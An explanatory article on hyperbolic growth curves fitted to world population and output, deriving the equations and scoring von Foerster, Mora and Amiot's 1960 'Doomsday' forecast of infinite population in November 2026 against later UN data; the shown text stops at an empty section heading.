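# Dated forecasts from hyperbolic growth fits and how they fared

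## What a hyperbolic growth curve is and how it yields a date

Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate rises with the size of the thing growing. A savings account at fixed interest grows exponentially, gaining the same percentage every year and doubling at equal intervals. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years. The curve therefore reaches infinity on a definite date, called the singularity date and written t0.

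Since 1960 researchers have fitted such curves to world population, and later to world output (the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation), and have read the date off the fit. The best-known forecast, published in *Science* as *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), put infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed and the population is still finite. Other authors have obtained dates from 1987 to 2078, some of which had already passed when they were published. Interest in the method has continued since the *Doomsday* date, partly because of artificial intelligence (AI). Roodman (2020) fitted a curve of this family to twelve thousand years of world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, while asking how far AI might change the pace of growth.

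### From a constant rate to a rising one

Take a population of size N and suppose that it grows by a constant fraction a each year. In symbols,

dN/dt = aN.

The left side is the number of people added per year. The solution is an exponential curve, which stays finite at every date. Its doubling time is about 0.69/a, or 69 years at 1% growth, whether the population is a thousand or a billion.

Von Foerster and colleagues let the growth rate itself rise with the population, as aN^(1/k), where k is a positive number to be found from the data. The equation becomes

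dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k).

To solve it, bring everything containing N to one side, which gives N^(−1−1/k) dN = a dt, and integrate:

−kN^(−1/k) = at + constant.

As N grows, the left side climbs towards zero from below. The right side climbs at a steady pace, so it must arrive at zero at some particular time. Call that time t0, which makes the constant −at0. Then

N^(−1/k) = (a/k)(t0 − t),

and raising both sides to the power −k gives the hyperbola:

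N = K/(t0 − t)^k, where K = (k/a)^k.

The date is a constant of integration, so anyone who knows a and k can calculate it from the population at any one moment. With k = 1, the simple hyperbola, the time left until that date is inversely proportional to the present population, so a plague that killed a third of humanity would lengthen it by half.

Two further results that follow are useful for checking forecasts. The percentage growth rate at time t is k/(t0 − t). The doubling time is a fixed share of the time remaining until t0, half of it when k = 1 and about 29% when k = 2.

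Biologists more often use a third curve, the logistic, in which the growth rate falls as the population nears a ceiling. It describes the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. In the table, all three curves start at size 1 with a growth rate of 1% a year. The logistic has a ceiling of 4, and the hyperbola has k = 1. The growth rate at each moment is in brackets.

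| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (1%) | 1.00 (1.00%) | 1.00 (1%) |
| 10 | 1.11 (1%) | 1.10 (0.97%) | 1.11 (1.1%) |
| 50 | 1.65 (1%) | 1.57 (0.81%) | 2.00 (2%) |
| 75 | 2.12 (1%) | 1.90 (0.70%) | 4.00 (4%) |
| 90 | 2.46 (1%) | 2.10 (0.63%) | 10.0 (10%) |
| 99 | 2.69 (1%) | 2.22 (0.59%) | 100 (100%) |
| 100 | 2.72 (1%) | 2.23 (0.59%) | infinite |

After ten years the three curves are almost impossible to tell apart. Even halfway to the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite, it is only about a fifth above the exponential, and nearly all of its explosive growth comes in the last tenth of the time before that date. The difference is much clearer over long spans. Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, compares the number of people added per year. When a population becomes ten times larger, that number becomes ten times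 larger under exponential growth and a hundred times larger under simple hyperbolic growth.

### Why population might grow this way

The usual explanation is a feedback loop between people and ideas, and the standard statement of it is Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer assumes that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population, and that the cost of making an invention does not depend on how many people use it. Doubling the population therefore doubles the growth rate of technology. He also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows until income per head returns to a fixed level, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer people. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the case k = 1.

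Korotayev and Malkov (2012) explain the arithmetic in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*. If a population rises from 10 million to 100 million, its technology must be able to support ten times as many people, and it has ten times as many potential inventors. Ten times as many inventors working on ten times the technology make the yearly advance in technology a hundred times as large, and population grows with it.

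Kremer also tested his model on the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their land areas, and so presumably as their starting populations. Chance alone would produce that order one time in 24. The result is suggestive, but it rests on only four regions, and the model was less accurate on population density. It predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, against an estimated 0.36.

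In the longer version of Kremer's model, the loop eventually breaks. Population cannot adjust immediately, so incomes rise slowly, and at high incomes people have fewer children. This is the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones, with births falling later than deaths. Kremer notes in a footnote that without this transition, his equation would produce infinite population in finite time.

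Economists disagree about how well the loop explains growth. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, by Garfinkel, objects that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when one of its main parameters is taken from newer data, and that it probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. Roodman (2026), the technical paper behind the 2020 essay, concludes instead that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. The algebra above offers some support for that view, since exponential growth requires 1/k to be exactly zero and any positive value leads to a singularity. Roodman makes the same point in a comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, where he estimates 1/k at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, or k at about 1.8. Even a good argument that 1/k is positive does not establish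 when a singularity would occur.

### Reading the date off a straight line

For the simple hyperbola there is a test that needs only a ruler. Turn N = K/(t0 − t) upside down:

1/N = (t0 − t)/K.

Under hyperbolic growth, the reciprocal of the population falls by the same amount every year. Plotted against time, it makes a straight line that reaches zero in the year t0. Physicists routinely use such plots for quantities that diverge at a phase transition, but Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, knew of no demographic paper that contained one.

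Kremer's population table, for example, lists 610 million people in 1700 and 3,019 million in 1960. If N is the population in billions, 1/N fell from 1.64 to 0.33 over those 260 years, or about 0.005 a year. At that rate, 1/N would take another 66 years to reach zero, in 2026.

Other pairs of years from the same table give different dates. A line through 1800 and 1960 reaches zero in 2028, one through 1850 and 1960 in 2033, and one through 1950 and 1960 in 2010. Researchers fit all the points at once, which makes the date less sensitive to individual points, but they still have to choose where the data should begin. On Yakovenko's plot, the points from 1700 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, while earlier points follow a line with about a quarter of the slope. If that is right, no single simple hyperbola describes the whole record.

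The plot also shows when hyperbolic growth is ending, because the points then bend away above the line. Several authors have drawn rounded-off hyperbolas, which level off or peak at a finite value near t0, to follow that bend. The bend is easy to miss at first, because on a 1/N scale the gap between eight billion people and infinitely many is the same as the gap between 610 million and 660 million. Large errors at the end of the curve therefore take up very little space at the bottom of the plot.

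When k is not 1, the reciprocal of N does not fall in a straight line. Plotting the logarithm of N against the logarithm of the time remaining gives a straight line of slope −k. But a researcher must choose t0 before drawing this graph, and the choice affects the slope.

### Why very different dates fit the same data

The growth rate on a hyperbola is k/(t0 − t), so a later t0 with a larger k can give the same growth rate today. If a population is growing at 2% a year, the singularity is 50 years away with k = 1 and 100 years away with k = 2. The two curves have the same population and growth rate today, but the growth rate is rising by 0.04 percentage points a year on the first and 0.02 on the second. Choosing between the two dates requires measuring that difference from patchy censuses of a population disturbed by wars and epidemics.

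Korotayev and Malkov fitted world population from the year 1 to 1973 and got a singularity date of 2014 with k fixed at 1, and 2065 with k fixed at 2. The first curve, a simple hyperbola, accounted for 99.91% of the variation in the data, and the second, steeper curve for 99.63%. Both imply growth of a little over 2% a year in 1973. The simple hyperbola fits better, but a quarter of a percentage point is weak grounds for choosing between dates 51 years apart, especially when the early data are uncertain.

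The difficulty remains when a computer chooses both k and t0. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, call the direct fit "highly degenerate" because many solutions have average errors within a few percent of each other. Their free fit to population gave k = 1.9 and a date of 2078. When they added a wave to the curve and varied which years they included, k and t0 rose together, from k = 1.20 with a date of 2034 to k = 1.46 with a date of 2062.

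Theory does not settle the matter, because it does not fix k. Kremer's simple model gives k = 1. If each invention adds a constant amount to technology instead of a constant percentage, his equations make growth proportional to roughly the two-thirds power of population, which means k = 1.5. His direct estimates of the power run from 0.91 to 1.43 (k from about 1.1 down to 0.7), depending on the weighting and the last year included. He advises treating these estimates with caution.

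AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a version of this formula for economic output. Its fits imply a k between about 1.3 and 2, and it reports that an economy growing at 1% a year would be roughly 200 years from infinite output. That figure corresponds to k = 2, and the low end of the range gives about 133 years.

### The figures for distant centuries are estimates

Nobody counted the world's population in the year 1, and the published estimates collected in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Estimates of World Population* range from 170 million to 400 million. The estimates for 1950 range from 2,400 million to 2,558 million, a spread of under 7%.

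Much of the literature relies on one book, the 1978 *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer took most of his early figures from it. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose series Korotayev and Malkov fitted, used it extensively for the years before 1500. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, judged its figures for most countries before 1500 "little more than guesses". In 35% of the countries, McEvedy and Jones's population figures exactly doubled between the years 1 and 1000. They also defended their low world total for the year 1 by arguing that it fit a smoothly rising curve better.

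Because of that last habit, a smooth curve's close fit to the data is weaker evidence than it appears. McEvedy and Jones had an exponential curve in mind, so they did not build a hyperbola into the data, but they did remove some of the irregularity that would have made any fit look worse.

Roodman's world output series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. That figure is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. DeLong (1998), an earlier attempt at the same series, combined Kremer's population figures with Maddison's incomes per head, which start only in 1820. Output estimates for premodern times are therefore largely population estimates converted into dollars, so fitting a curve to both does not provide two independent tests of it.

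Kremer argues against such worries that early growth was so slow that even a large proportional error in it is tiny in absolute terms. His figures are under 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Three rival data sets also show growth rising with population. This is persuasive evidence that growth accelerated, but it helps much less with predicting a date, because the strength of the relation differs by more than half across the three data sets. Garfinkel's verdict of "significant ignorance about pre-modern growth rates" seems fair for that purpose.

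### Four questions for every forecast

A forecast of infinite growth by a given date is always wrong if taken literally, since nothing on a finite planet becomes infinite, and most of these authors knew that. Korotayev and Malkov say the real message of the 1960 paper was that the old pattern of growth would have to end before 2026. Johansen and Sornette treat a singularity as the sign of a change of regime, and count a slowdown 80 years before it as part of that change. Almost any future is compatible with a forecast read this loosely. A stricter reading, which gives the date some meaning, is that growth should keep accelerating until shortly before t0 and that a slowdown decades earlier counts as a miss.

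A fitted hyperbola gives a size and a growth rate for every year before the singularity date, t0, so a forecast can be checked before t0 arrives. For example, a simple hyperbola that is 20 years from t0 requires current growth of 5% a year. When t0 is still in the future, the path so far is the only evidence for judging the forecast. Size and growth rate need separate checks, because a total can stay near the curve for years after growth has begun to slow.

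Von Foerster and colleagues gave their date a margin of error of 5.5 years, and Roodman gave his a margin of 16 years. These margins measure how precisely the data determine t0, assuming the curve has the right form. They don't account for the chance that the form is wrong, as Roodman notes about his own margin. A margin may therefore be narrow only because the data series is long and the formula is rigid.

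*Did it beat a rival forecast available at the time?* A curve that eventually fails can still have been the best available forecast for thirty years. It should be compared with a rival from the time, such as the projections by other authors that Von Foerster and colleagues plotted on their graph, or the assumption that growth would stay at its latest rate. Where nobody published a rival, one can fit both the hyperbolic curve and an alternative to the data up to some year and score them on later data. The later period has to be long, since curves that start from the same size and growth rate can stay close together for a decade or more.

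## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in 2026

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna, was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. In 1960 he, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Their paper in *Science* uses an engineer's vocabulary, with "elements" for people and "dooms-time" for the years left until the singularity date. The argument begins with an imaginary population and doesn't turn to human beings until the second page.

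### A coalition against nature

The imaginary population has unlimited food, no dangers and no rivalry. All its members have the same fertility and lifespan. Births minus deaths per head, called productivity and written a, is then constant, so the population grows exponentially.

In real populations, crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find, so biologists usually let *a* fall as numbers rise, as in the logistic curve. Forecasters had already applied that curve to humans, with poor results. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, the biologist Raymond Pearl and others predicted successive ceilings, and world population passed each one without stopping.

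Von Foerster and his co-authors used game theory to explain why humans might be different. Animals that cannot communicate are in a game with many players, where one animal's gain is almost always another's loss. Humans can communicate and so form coalitions. As these grow, the population comes to resemble a single player with nature as its only opponent. A larger coalition is better at removing hazards and improving living conditions, so a should rise with population. As evidence they cite the long build-up of organised societies, the growth of cities in recent centuries and the spread of mass communication in recent decades. They then set a = a0N^(1/k), which gives the hyperbola derived in the previous section.

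"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" presents the coalition model as a tentative hypothesis, and the model has some gaps. It assumes that the growth rate per person, a, is a "weak function" of population, rising only slightly as numbers grow. But in the paper's fit, a rises with population to the power 1/k, which is about 1.01, so doubling the population roughly doubles the growth rate. Smith and Moore ask in an exercise for mathematics students whether this power was small, as the model had assumed, and the paper's own figures show that it was not.

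World population is also the wrong number to use before about 1500 if growth depends on how many people can cooperate. Until then, which was most of the two thousand years in question, people in the Americas had no contact with people in Europe or Asia and could not form a coalition with them. Kremer's later model, in which more people means more inventors, leads to the same equation without any coalition, so a close fit to the population record cannot show which mechanism was at work.

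### Fitting the curve to 24 estimates

The authors found 24 published estimates of world population, covering about a hundred generations from the time of Christ to 1958. Their sources included the *Encyclopedia Americana* and the *World Almanac*. They dropped figures that seemed to repeat others, to avoid counting the same estimate twice. According to a note, the calculations left out 1958.

They then calculated three numbers using the method of least squares, which chooses the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences from the data.

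| Quantity | Fitted value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | 2026.87 ± 5.50 | the year in which population becomes infinite |
| K | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 | the population one year before t0, 179 billion |
| k | 0.990 ± 0.009 | how steeply the curve rises near t0 |

The full forecast is N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99. Because the exponent is close to 1, this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. For late 1960 it gives growth of 1.5% a year and a doubling time of 33 years. The paper states the doubling time as 0.445 of the time remaining, which would make it 29 years, but its formula gives 0.503. This error does not affect the forecast date.

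The root-mean-square deviation, a measure of the typical gap between curve and data, was about 7%, which is a good fit for a formula with three adjustable numbers covering two thousand years. The formula also matches population tables published later reasonably well, at least for recent centuries. For 1700 it gives 580 million people, and Kremer's table has 610 million. For the year 1, however, it gives about 95 million, while the lowest estimate in the U.S. Census Bureau's collection is 170 million. Either the early figures used in the fit were well below later estimates, or the curve missed them by much more than 7%.

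The margin of 5.5 years on the date, which runs from mid-2021 to mid-2032, looks too narrow. Encyclopedias and almanacs often take their numbers from the same few scholars, so the 24 estimates may contain much less information than 24 independent ones would, even after the authors had removed the obvious copies. A different data set can also move the date a long way. Johansen and Sornette's free fit put it in 2078, a shift of more than nine times the margin.

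The authors were also confident because their data covered nearly two thousand years and the date was less than 70 years off, so they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond the last observation. That is correct in years, but the extrapolation in population is enormous. On the fitted curve, population doubles fewer than five times between the year 1 and 1958, and infinitely many times between 1958 and 2026.

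### What Charlemagne could have known

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" supports its date with hypothetical forecasts by earlier rulers. With the equation and the population evidence available to him, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, according to the paper. Elizabeth I could have come within 110 years and Napoleon within 30. The paper puts the error for a forecast made in 1960 at about ten years. It describes the calculations behind these figures as simple but does not include them.

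Each error is measured from 2026.87, the date given by the 1960 fit, rather than from an observed event. The exercise shows how closely a fit to the early data agrees with a fit to all the data, which include the early data. Charlemagne's error would still have been 300 years if world population had stopped growing in 1961, because the calculation uses no data after 1958.

The errors shrink partly because the date is getting closer. The next table shows the error divided by the time remaining, using a round year for each ruler.

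| Forecaster | Year | Years until 2026.87 | Stated error in years | Error as a share of the time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne | 800 | 1,227 | 300 | 24% |
| Elizabeth I | 1600 | 427 | 110 | 26% |
| Napoleon | 1810 | 217 | 30 | 14% |
| The authors | 1960 | 67 | 10 | 15% |

On this measure, adding data from 1600 to 1810 improved the forecast, because population growth became fast enough to measure in that period. Adding data from about 800 to 1600, or from 1810 to 1960, did not improve it.

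The errors are also more serious than they sound. An Elizabethan forecast 110 years too early would have put infinite population in 1917. One 110 years too late that started from the right population in 1600 would have given only about half the curve's figure for 1950. The 1960 paper had enough data for a held-out test, such as fitting the curve to its estimates up to 1800 and comparing the result with the population in 1900 and 1950. Such a test would have exposed errors of this kind.

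Charlemagne would have had trouble getting within 300 years of 2026. On a simple hyperbola, the time left until population becomes infinite is one divided by the growth rate, so he would have needed to know that world population was growing by between 0.065% and 0.108% a year. Nobody in the year 800 could measure that, so the hypothetical forecast relies on evidence that became available only later.

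"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also extends the curve backwards, mostly for fun. The curve gives about 200,000 people a million years ago. Twelve million years ago it gives no more than about 15,000 "Abominable Coal Men", the paper's name for *Oreopithecus*, a fossil ape from the coal of Tuscany. It puts the first human (N = 1) at about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The paper cites an age for the universe of 24 billion years, and astronomers now put it at about 14 billion.

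"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" explains this absurd result by noting that the equation assumes people who can communicate, an assumption that loses its meaning in the distant past. That is sensible, and the same reasoning applies to the future. If the equation holds only while certain conditions last, its date is only as good as the case for those conditions lasting until 2026.

### How seriously the authors meant the date

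The paper's subtitle states the main condition for population to approach infinity on that day, which is that it grows as it has for the last two millennia. Some of the press left this condition out, as in Science News' headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* was more careful and listed other conditions for the forecast to come true, including no nuclear war, a cooperative world society and an unlimited supply of food. It also reported that von Foerster did not really believe population would become infinite in 66 years, and was using the equation to draw attention to the problem.

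The choice of day was a joke. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), an excerpt from a *Science* news story, repeats the explanation that *The New York Times* gave at the time. Von Foerster looked for a suitable date near the centre of his eleven-year range and found a Friday the 13th in November 2026. 13 November was also his birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who studies populations, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that with a margin of 5.5 years the science did not support naming a day.

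The decimals are a little suspicious, however. The date 2026.87 falls on 14 November 2026, and rounding to two decimal places allows a day or two on either side, a range that includes von Foerster's birthday. Either the match was luck or he adjusted the last digits to produce it. A shift of a few weeks would have been negligible compared with the margin of 5.5 years.

The paper does defend the year with real data, and claims to predict it to within about ten years. It also uses the curve to enter a public argument between pessimists, who expected population to outrun food and other resources, and optimists, who expected technology to keep up. On food, it sides with the optimists. It argues that population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, so people had always found the technology to feed themselves and would probably do so for at least three more generations.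 DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, points out that this broke with the fear of famine that went back to Malthus. The paper instead warns of a lack of room, predicting that the great-great-grandchildren of people living in 1960 will be "squeezed to death".

Under the paper's equation, severe crowding comes very late. A year before the singularity date, the population is 179 billion, which would make the world's land about as crowded as Bangladesh is now. The population reaches one person per square metre of land about eleven hours before the end. Nobody could have taken that part literally, and the advice that fills the paper's last page was meant to prevent such crowding.

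"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at any chosen level by keeping births equal to deaths. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, it had to act on fertility. In 1960 this would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to an average of slightly more than two children per family. The paper predicted that the task would become harder every year because the gap between births and deaths was widening. It listed ideas already in circulation, including legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children, the loss of tax deductions and emigration into space. It added that the space travellers should not be permitted to return.

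Cohen was therefore only half right in complaining to Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does not include such a choice, but the last page of the paper calls for smaller families. Von Foerster and his co-authors did not foresee that birth rates might fall without a peoplo-stat.

The paper is vague about whether the control would be voluntary. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went to von Foerster's archive at the University of Illinois partly to find out. The best evidence in the archive is his exchange with a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the paper in *TIME*. She had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again in middle age, and she wrote that overpopulation would soon take care of itself if the law let women have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly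 and promised to use what influence he had. This suggests that he favoured birth control over compulsion, but it is a single private letter to a sympathetic stranger, and *TIME* reported that he considered heavy taxes on larger families a comparatively painless method.

The archive also shows that the authors carefully revised the paper for effect. In an early version, humanity would "choke" to death, which they changed to the funnier "squeezed". Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and MacEachern sees a performer's instincts in how he kept a straight face in public. According to MacEachern, von Foerster never wrote about human demography again after defending the paper, though a 1966 report from his laboratory is titled *The Numbers of Man, Past and Future*.

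Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the 1960 paper with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the paper was a tongue-in-cheek way of making two points: that models of a stationary population were hopeless, and that humanity should act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it. Both points are easy to find in the 1960 paper. Rocha also suggests a larger lesson, that extrapolation itself fails because complex systems adapt and regulate themselves. The 1960 paper gives this less support, since von Foerster and his coauthors extrapolate the success of food technology "with considerable confidence" and offer the Charlemagne test as a reason to trust the curve.

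The evidence suggests that the authors chose the exact day as a joke but meant the equation seriously. They seem to have believed that population growth was leading to a crisis in the early twenty-first century, and that people could and should avert it.

### The objections of 1961 and 1962

Demographers objected to the forecast, and the exchange in *Science* went on for a year and a half. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the exchange in order. The first critical letters, including one by J. S. Robertson, V. P. Bond and E. P. Cronkite, appeared on 24 March 1961, and von Foerster and colleagues answered in the same issue. In June the demographer Ansley Coale published a two-page letter on population density and growth, and von Foerster's group replied in six pages.

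At least one of the letters was itself a joke. *Science* sent it to von Foerster before publication, and he mistook it for an attack and wrote a withering rebuttal. According to MacEachern, von Foerster learned at the last moment that the writer was joking and had to revise it in a hurry.

One of the critics' objections was biological. Under the equation, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but a human pregnancy lasts nine months, and according to Slashdot, demographers pointed out that population could not double faster than that. The objection is correct and rules out the singularity, but it does not affect the first 64 years of the forecast, because the equation reaches a nine-month doubling time only in the spring of 2025.

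The equation passes stricter limits much earlier. The next table shows when it passes three of them, assuming that women of childbearing age make up a quarter of the population and that the world had about 35 births a year per thousand people in 1960.

| What the equation requires | When | Population on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Growth above 3.5% a year, impossible at the 1960 birth rate even if nobody died | 1998 | 6.5 billion |
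| Growth above 25% a year, impossible even if every woman of childbearing age had a baby every year and nobody died | late 2022 | 46 billion |
| A doubling in under nine months | spring 2025 | 120 billion |

The 1998 limit is the most damaging. Growth had sped up by 1960 largely because death rates were falling while birth rates stayed high. Death rates cannot fall below zero, so this kind of acceleration has to stop once growth equals the birth rate. After that, the equation holds only if women have more children every year, and the paper gives no reason why they would. The paper missed this problem because it combined births and deaths into one number, a, although demographers had been forecasting the two separately since the 1930s.

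The demographers' method also had a weakness. It depended on assumptions about future birth and death rates, and the usual assumption was that growth would settle down. Natural scientists on the other side of the argument replied that it never had. In 1960 the record supported them, since population had exceeded every ceiling that forecasters had set. The two sides disagreed about whether to trust the long-run trend in total population or an account of the births and deaths that produce it.

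*"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*, the authors' last contribution to the exchange, appeared on 13 April 1962. Demographers ordinarily use "projection" for a calculation of what will happen if certain birth and death rates hold, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. Official agencies prefer to publish projections, which leave the reader to decide whether the rates are realistic.

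The 1960 paper can be read as a forecast, based on its title, or as a projection, based on the "if" in its subtitle. Later events can hardly refute the projection, though a critic can still dispute the arithmetic or deny that past growth followed the curve. But the authors also wrote that doomsday could be predicted to within about ten years. That claim depends on the condition holding until close to 2026, so it is fair to hold them to it.

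The public health expert Harold Dorn treated the paper as a forecast. In *Science* early in 1962, he predicted that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as quoted by Slashdot. But MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's population figures stayed fairly accurate until about 1993.

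## How the 1960 forecast did, decade by decade

On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people. The equation that Von Foerster and his colleagues published in 1960 approximated the total well for more than thirty years, then became badly wrong. Its growth rates became inaccurate about twenty years before its totals did.

The standard record for scoring the forecast is the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which the UN Population Division's website still presented as its latest edition in October 2026. Another edition was due in July 2026, but according to The Overpopulation Project's *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), the UN has postponed it to 2027, partly because of cuts in foreign aid. The 2024 edition contains estimates up to 2023 and projections from 2024 onwards, so the 2025 figure below is a projection made one year ahead.

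### Predicted and actual population

On 1 January 2000, for example, 26.87 years remained until the singularity date of 2026.87. Raising 26.87 to the power 0.99 gives 26.00, and dividing 179 billion by 26.00 gives a predicted population of 6.88 billion. The annual UN series reproduced in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives 6.13 billion for that day, so the prediction was 0.75 billion, or 12.3%, too high.

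| 1 January | Equation (billions) | UN figure (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 2.99 | −6.7% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.66 | −10.4% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.41 | −10.0% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.28 | −4.7% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.13 | +12.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.98 | +56% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 | +238% |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.20 | +1,075% |

Uncertainty about the true population barely affects these results. The World Bank's *Population, Total for World* (2026) stays within 0.6% of the UN series from 1960 to 2025.

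The curve was already too low when the paper appeared. In 1950 it had been within 2% of the UN figure, but over the next ten years population grew by 1.9% a year while the curve rose by 1.4% a year. The gap was no larger than the original fit's typical error of about 7%, so it was not in itself a reason to reject the equation. The curve reached three billion in September 1964, more than four years after the actual population did.

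The curve quickly made up that delay. It passed six billion at the start of 1996, seven billion in the middle of 2000 and eight billion in October 2003. The world's population passed eight billion early in 2022. The eighth billion took a little over three years on the curve and about twelve in reality.

### "Ahead of schedule"

The forecast still looked good in checks published in 1975 and 1987. In "Is Doomsday on Target?", published in *Science* in July 1975, the mathematician James Serrin found that population was keeping up with the equation. Stuart Umpleby, who studied cybernetics and management at George Washington University, published a letter in *Science* in September 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In a longer 1990 article, "The Scientific Revolution in Demography", he compared the argument between demographers and natural scientists to the scientific revolutions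 described by the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, with the natural scientists offering the new theory.

The UN's current figures confirm that population was ahead of the curve on all three occasions, but they also show the lead shrinking. In July 1975 population was 12% above the curve, or nearly six years ahead of it. By September 1987 the lead was 7%, or about two and a half years, and by the spring of 1990 it was 5%, or less than two years. A population following the equation would have kept a steady percentage lead.

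The phrase "ahead of schedule" also makes an error sound like a success. A forecast that is 11% too low is as inaccurate as one that is 11% too high. Here the population was larger than forecast, so the error seemed to make the warning more urgent.

In August 1987, a month before Umpleby's letter, *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987) concluded from the same numbers that growth was slowing and would stop in about a hundred years. It forecast six billion people by the end of the century, which is within about 2% of the UN's current figure for 2000. Both accounts were accurate about 1987, but the one that considered the growth rate was much more useful for predicting later population.

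### The growth rate failed first

In the equation, the population's annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. The next table compares that rate at the middle of each year with the growth the UN records for that year.

| Year | Equation | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.49% | 1.58% |
| 1970 | 1.76% | 2.06% |
| 1974 | 1.89% | 1.88% |
| 1980 | 2.14% | 1.80% |
| 1990 | 2.72% | 1.76% |
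| 2000 | 3.75% | 1.35% |
| 2010 | 6.05% | 1.27% |
| 2020 | 15.5% | 0.90% |
| 2025 | 72% | 0.84% |

Actual growth was faster than the equation required in every year from 1950 to 1973. It fell below the required rate in 1974 and has stayed below it since. The World Bank's *Population Growth for World* (2025), which measures growth from one July to the next, also dates this fall to mid-1974.

The total crossed the curve much later, at the end of 1993. In mid-1974 the curve was 11% too low. Each year, the percentage gap between the curve and the population changes by roughly the difference between their growth rates. The curve grew faster than the population by about 0.1 percentage points in 1975, 0.3 in 1980 and 1.0 in 1990. The difference averaged about 0.6 points over the whole period, so the gap took between nineteen and twenty years to close.

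Part of the delay was therefore luck, because the curve started too low. If it had started from the correct population in 1960 and grown at the same rates, it would have overtaken the real total in 1987, and its error for 2000 would have been 20% instead of 12%.

This lag explains most of the disagreement about when the forecast failed. MacEachern's date of about 1993, which Gibbs reports, is right for the total. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was ahead of schedule at the halfway point, which he puts in 1994. On today's figures, population and the forecast were almost exactly equal at the start of 1994. After adding data up to 2010, Willms found that the record no longer supported the model. *End of the world in 2026?*, which plots the curve against the data, puts the departure at around 2000, when the gap had become easy to see.

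Other writers give earlier dates. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) says the equation stayed on track through 1973, the last full year in which growth was fast enough. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) says the divergence became evident from the late 1970s. But it dates the underlying change in the pattern of growth to about six decades ago, and *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* dates it to about 1966. The earliest date is 1960, from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019).

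Drozd-Rzoska and her colleagues plot one divided by the growth rate against time, which shows why the 1960s matter. Hyperbolic growth gives a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity date. Under the 1960 equation, the value should have fallen from 64 years in 1963 to 1.4 years in 2025, but it rose from 44 years to 119. It began rising while population was still well above the curve and growing faster than the equation required.

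Any year from 1963 to about 1971 is a defensible date for the end of the acceleration in population growth, so 1960 is a little early. Growth peaked at 2.28% in 1963, but that peak was partly a rebound from the famine in China, which had held world growth down between 1959 and 1961. Growth then stayed close to 2% until the early 1970s. Even 1971 is 55 years before the singularity date, so the forecast fails under the stricter reading, which requires growth to keep accelerating until shortly before 2026.

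The forecast still fails if the singularity date is moved to mid-2032, the late end of its margin of error. With the same k, the growth rates would cross in 1977 instead of 1974, and population would have had to grow by about 14% in 2025.

### Against other forecasts of the time

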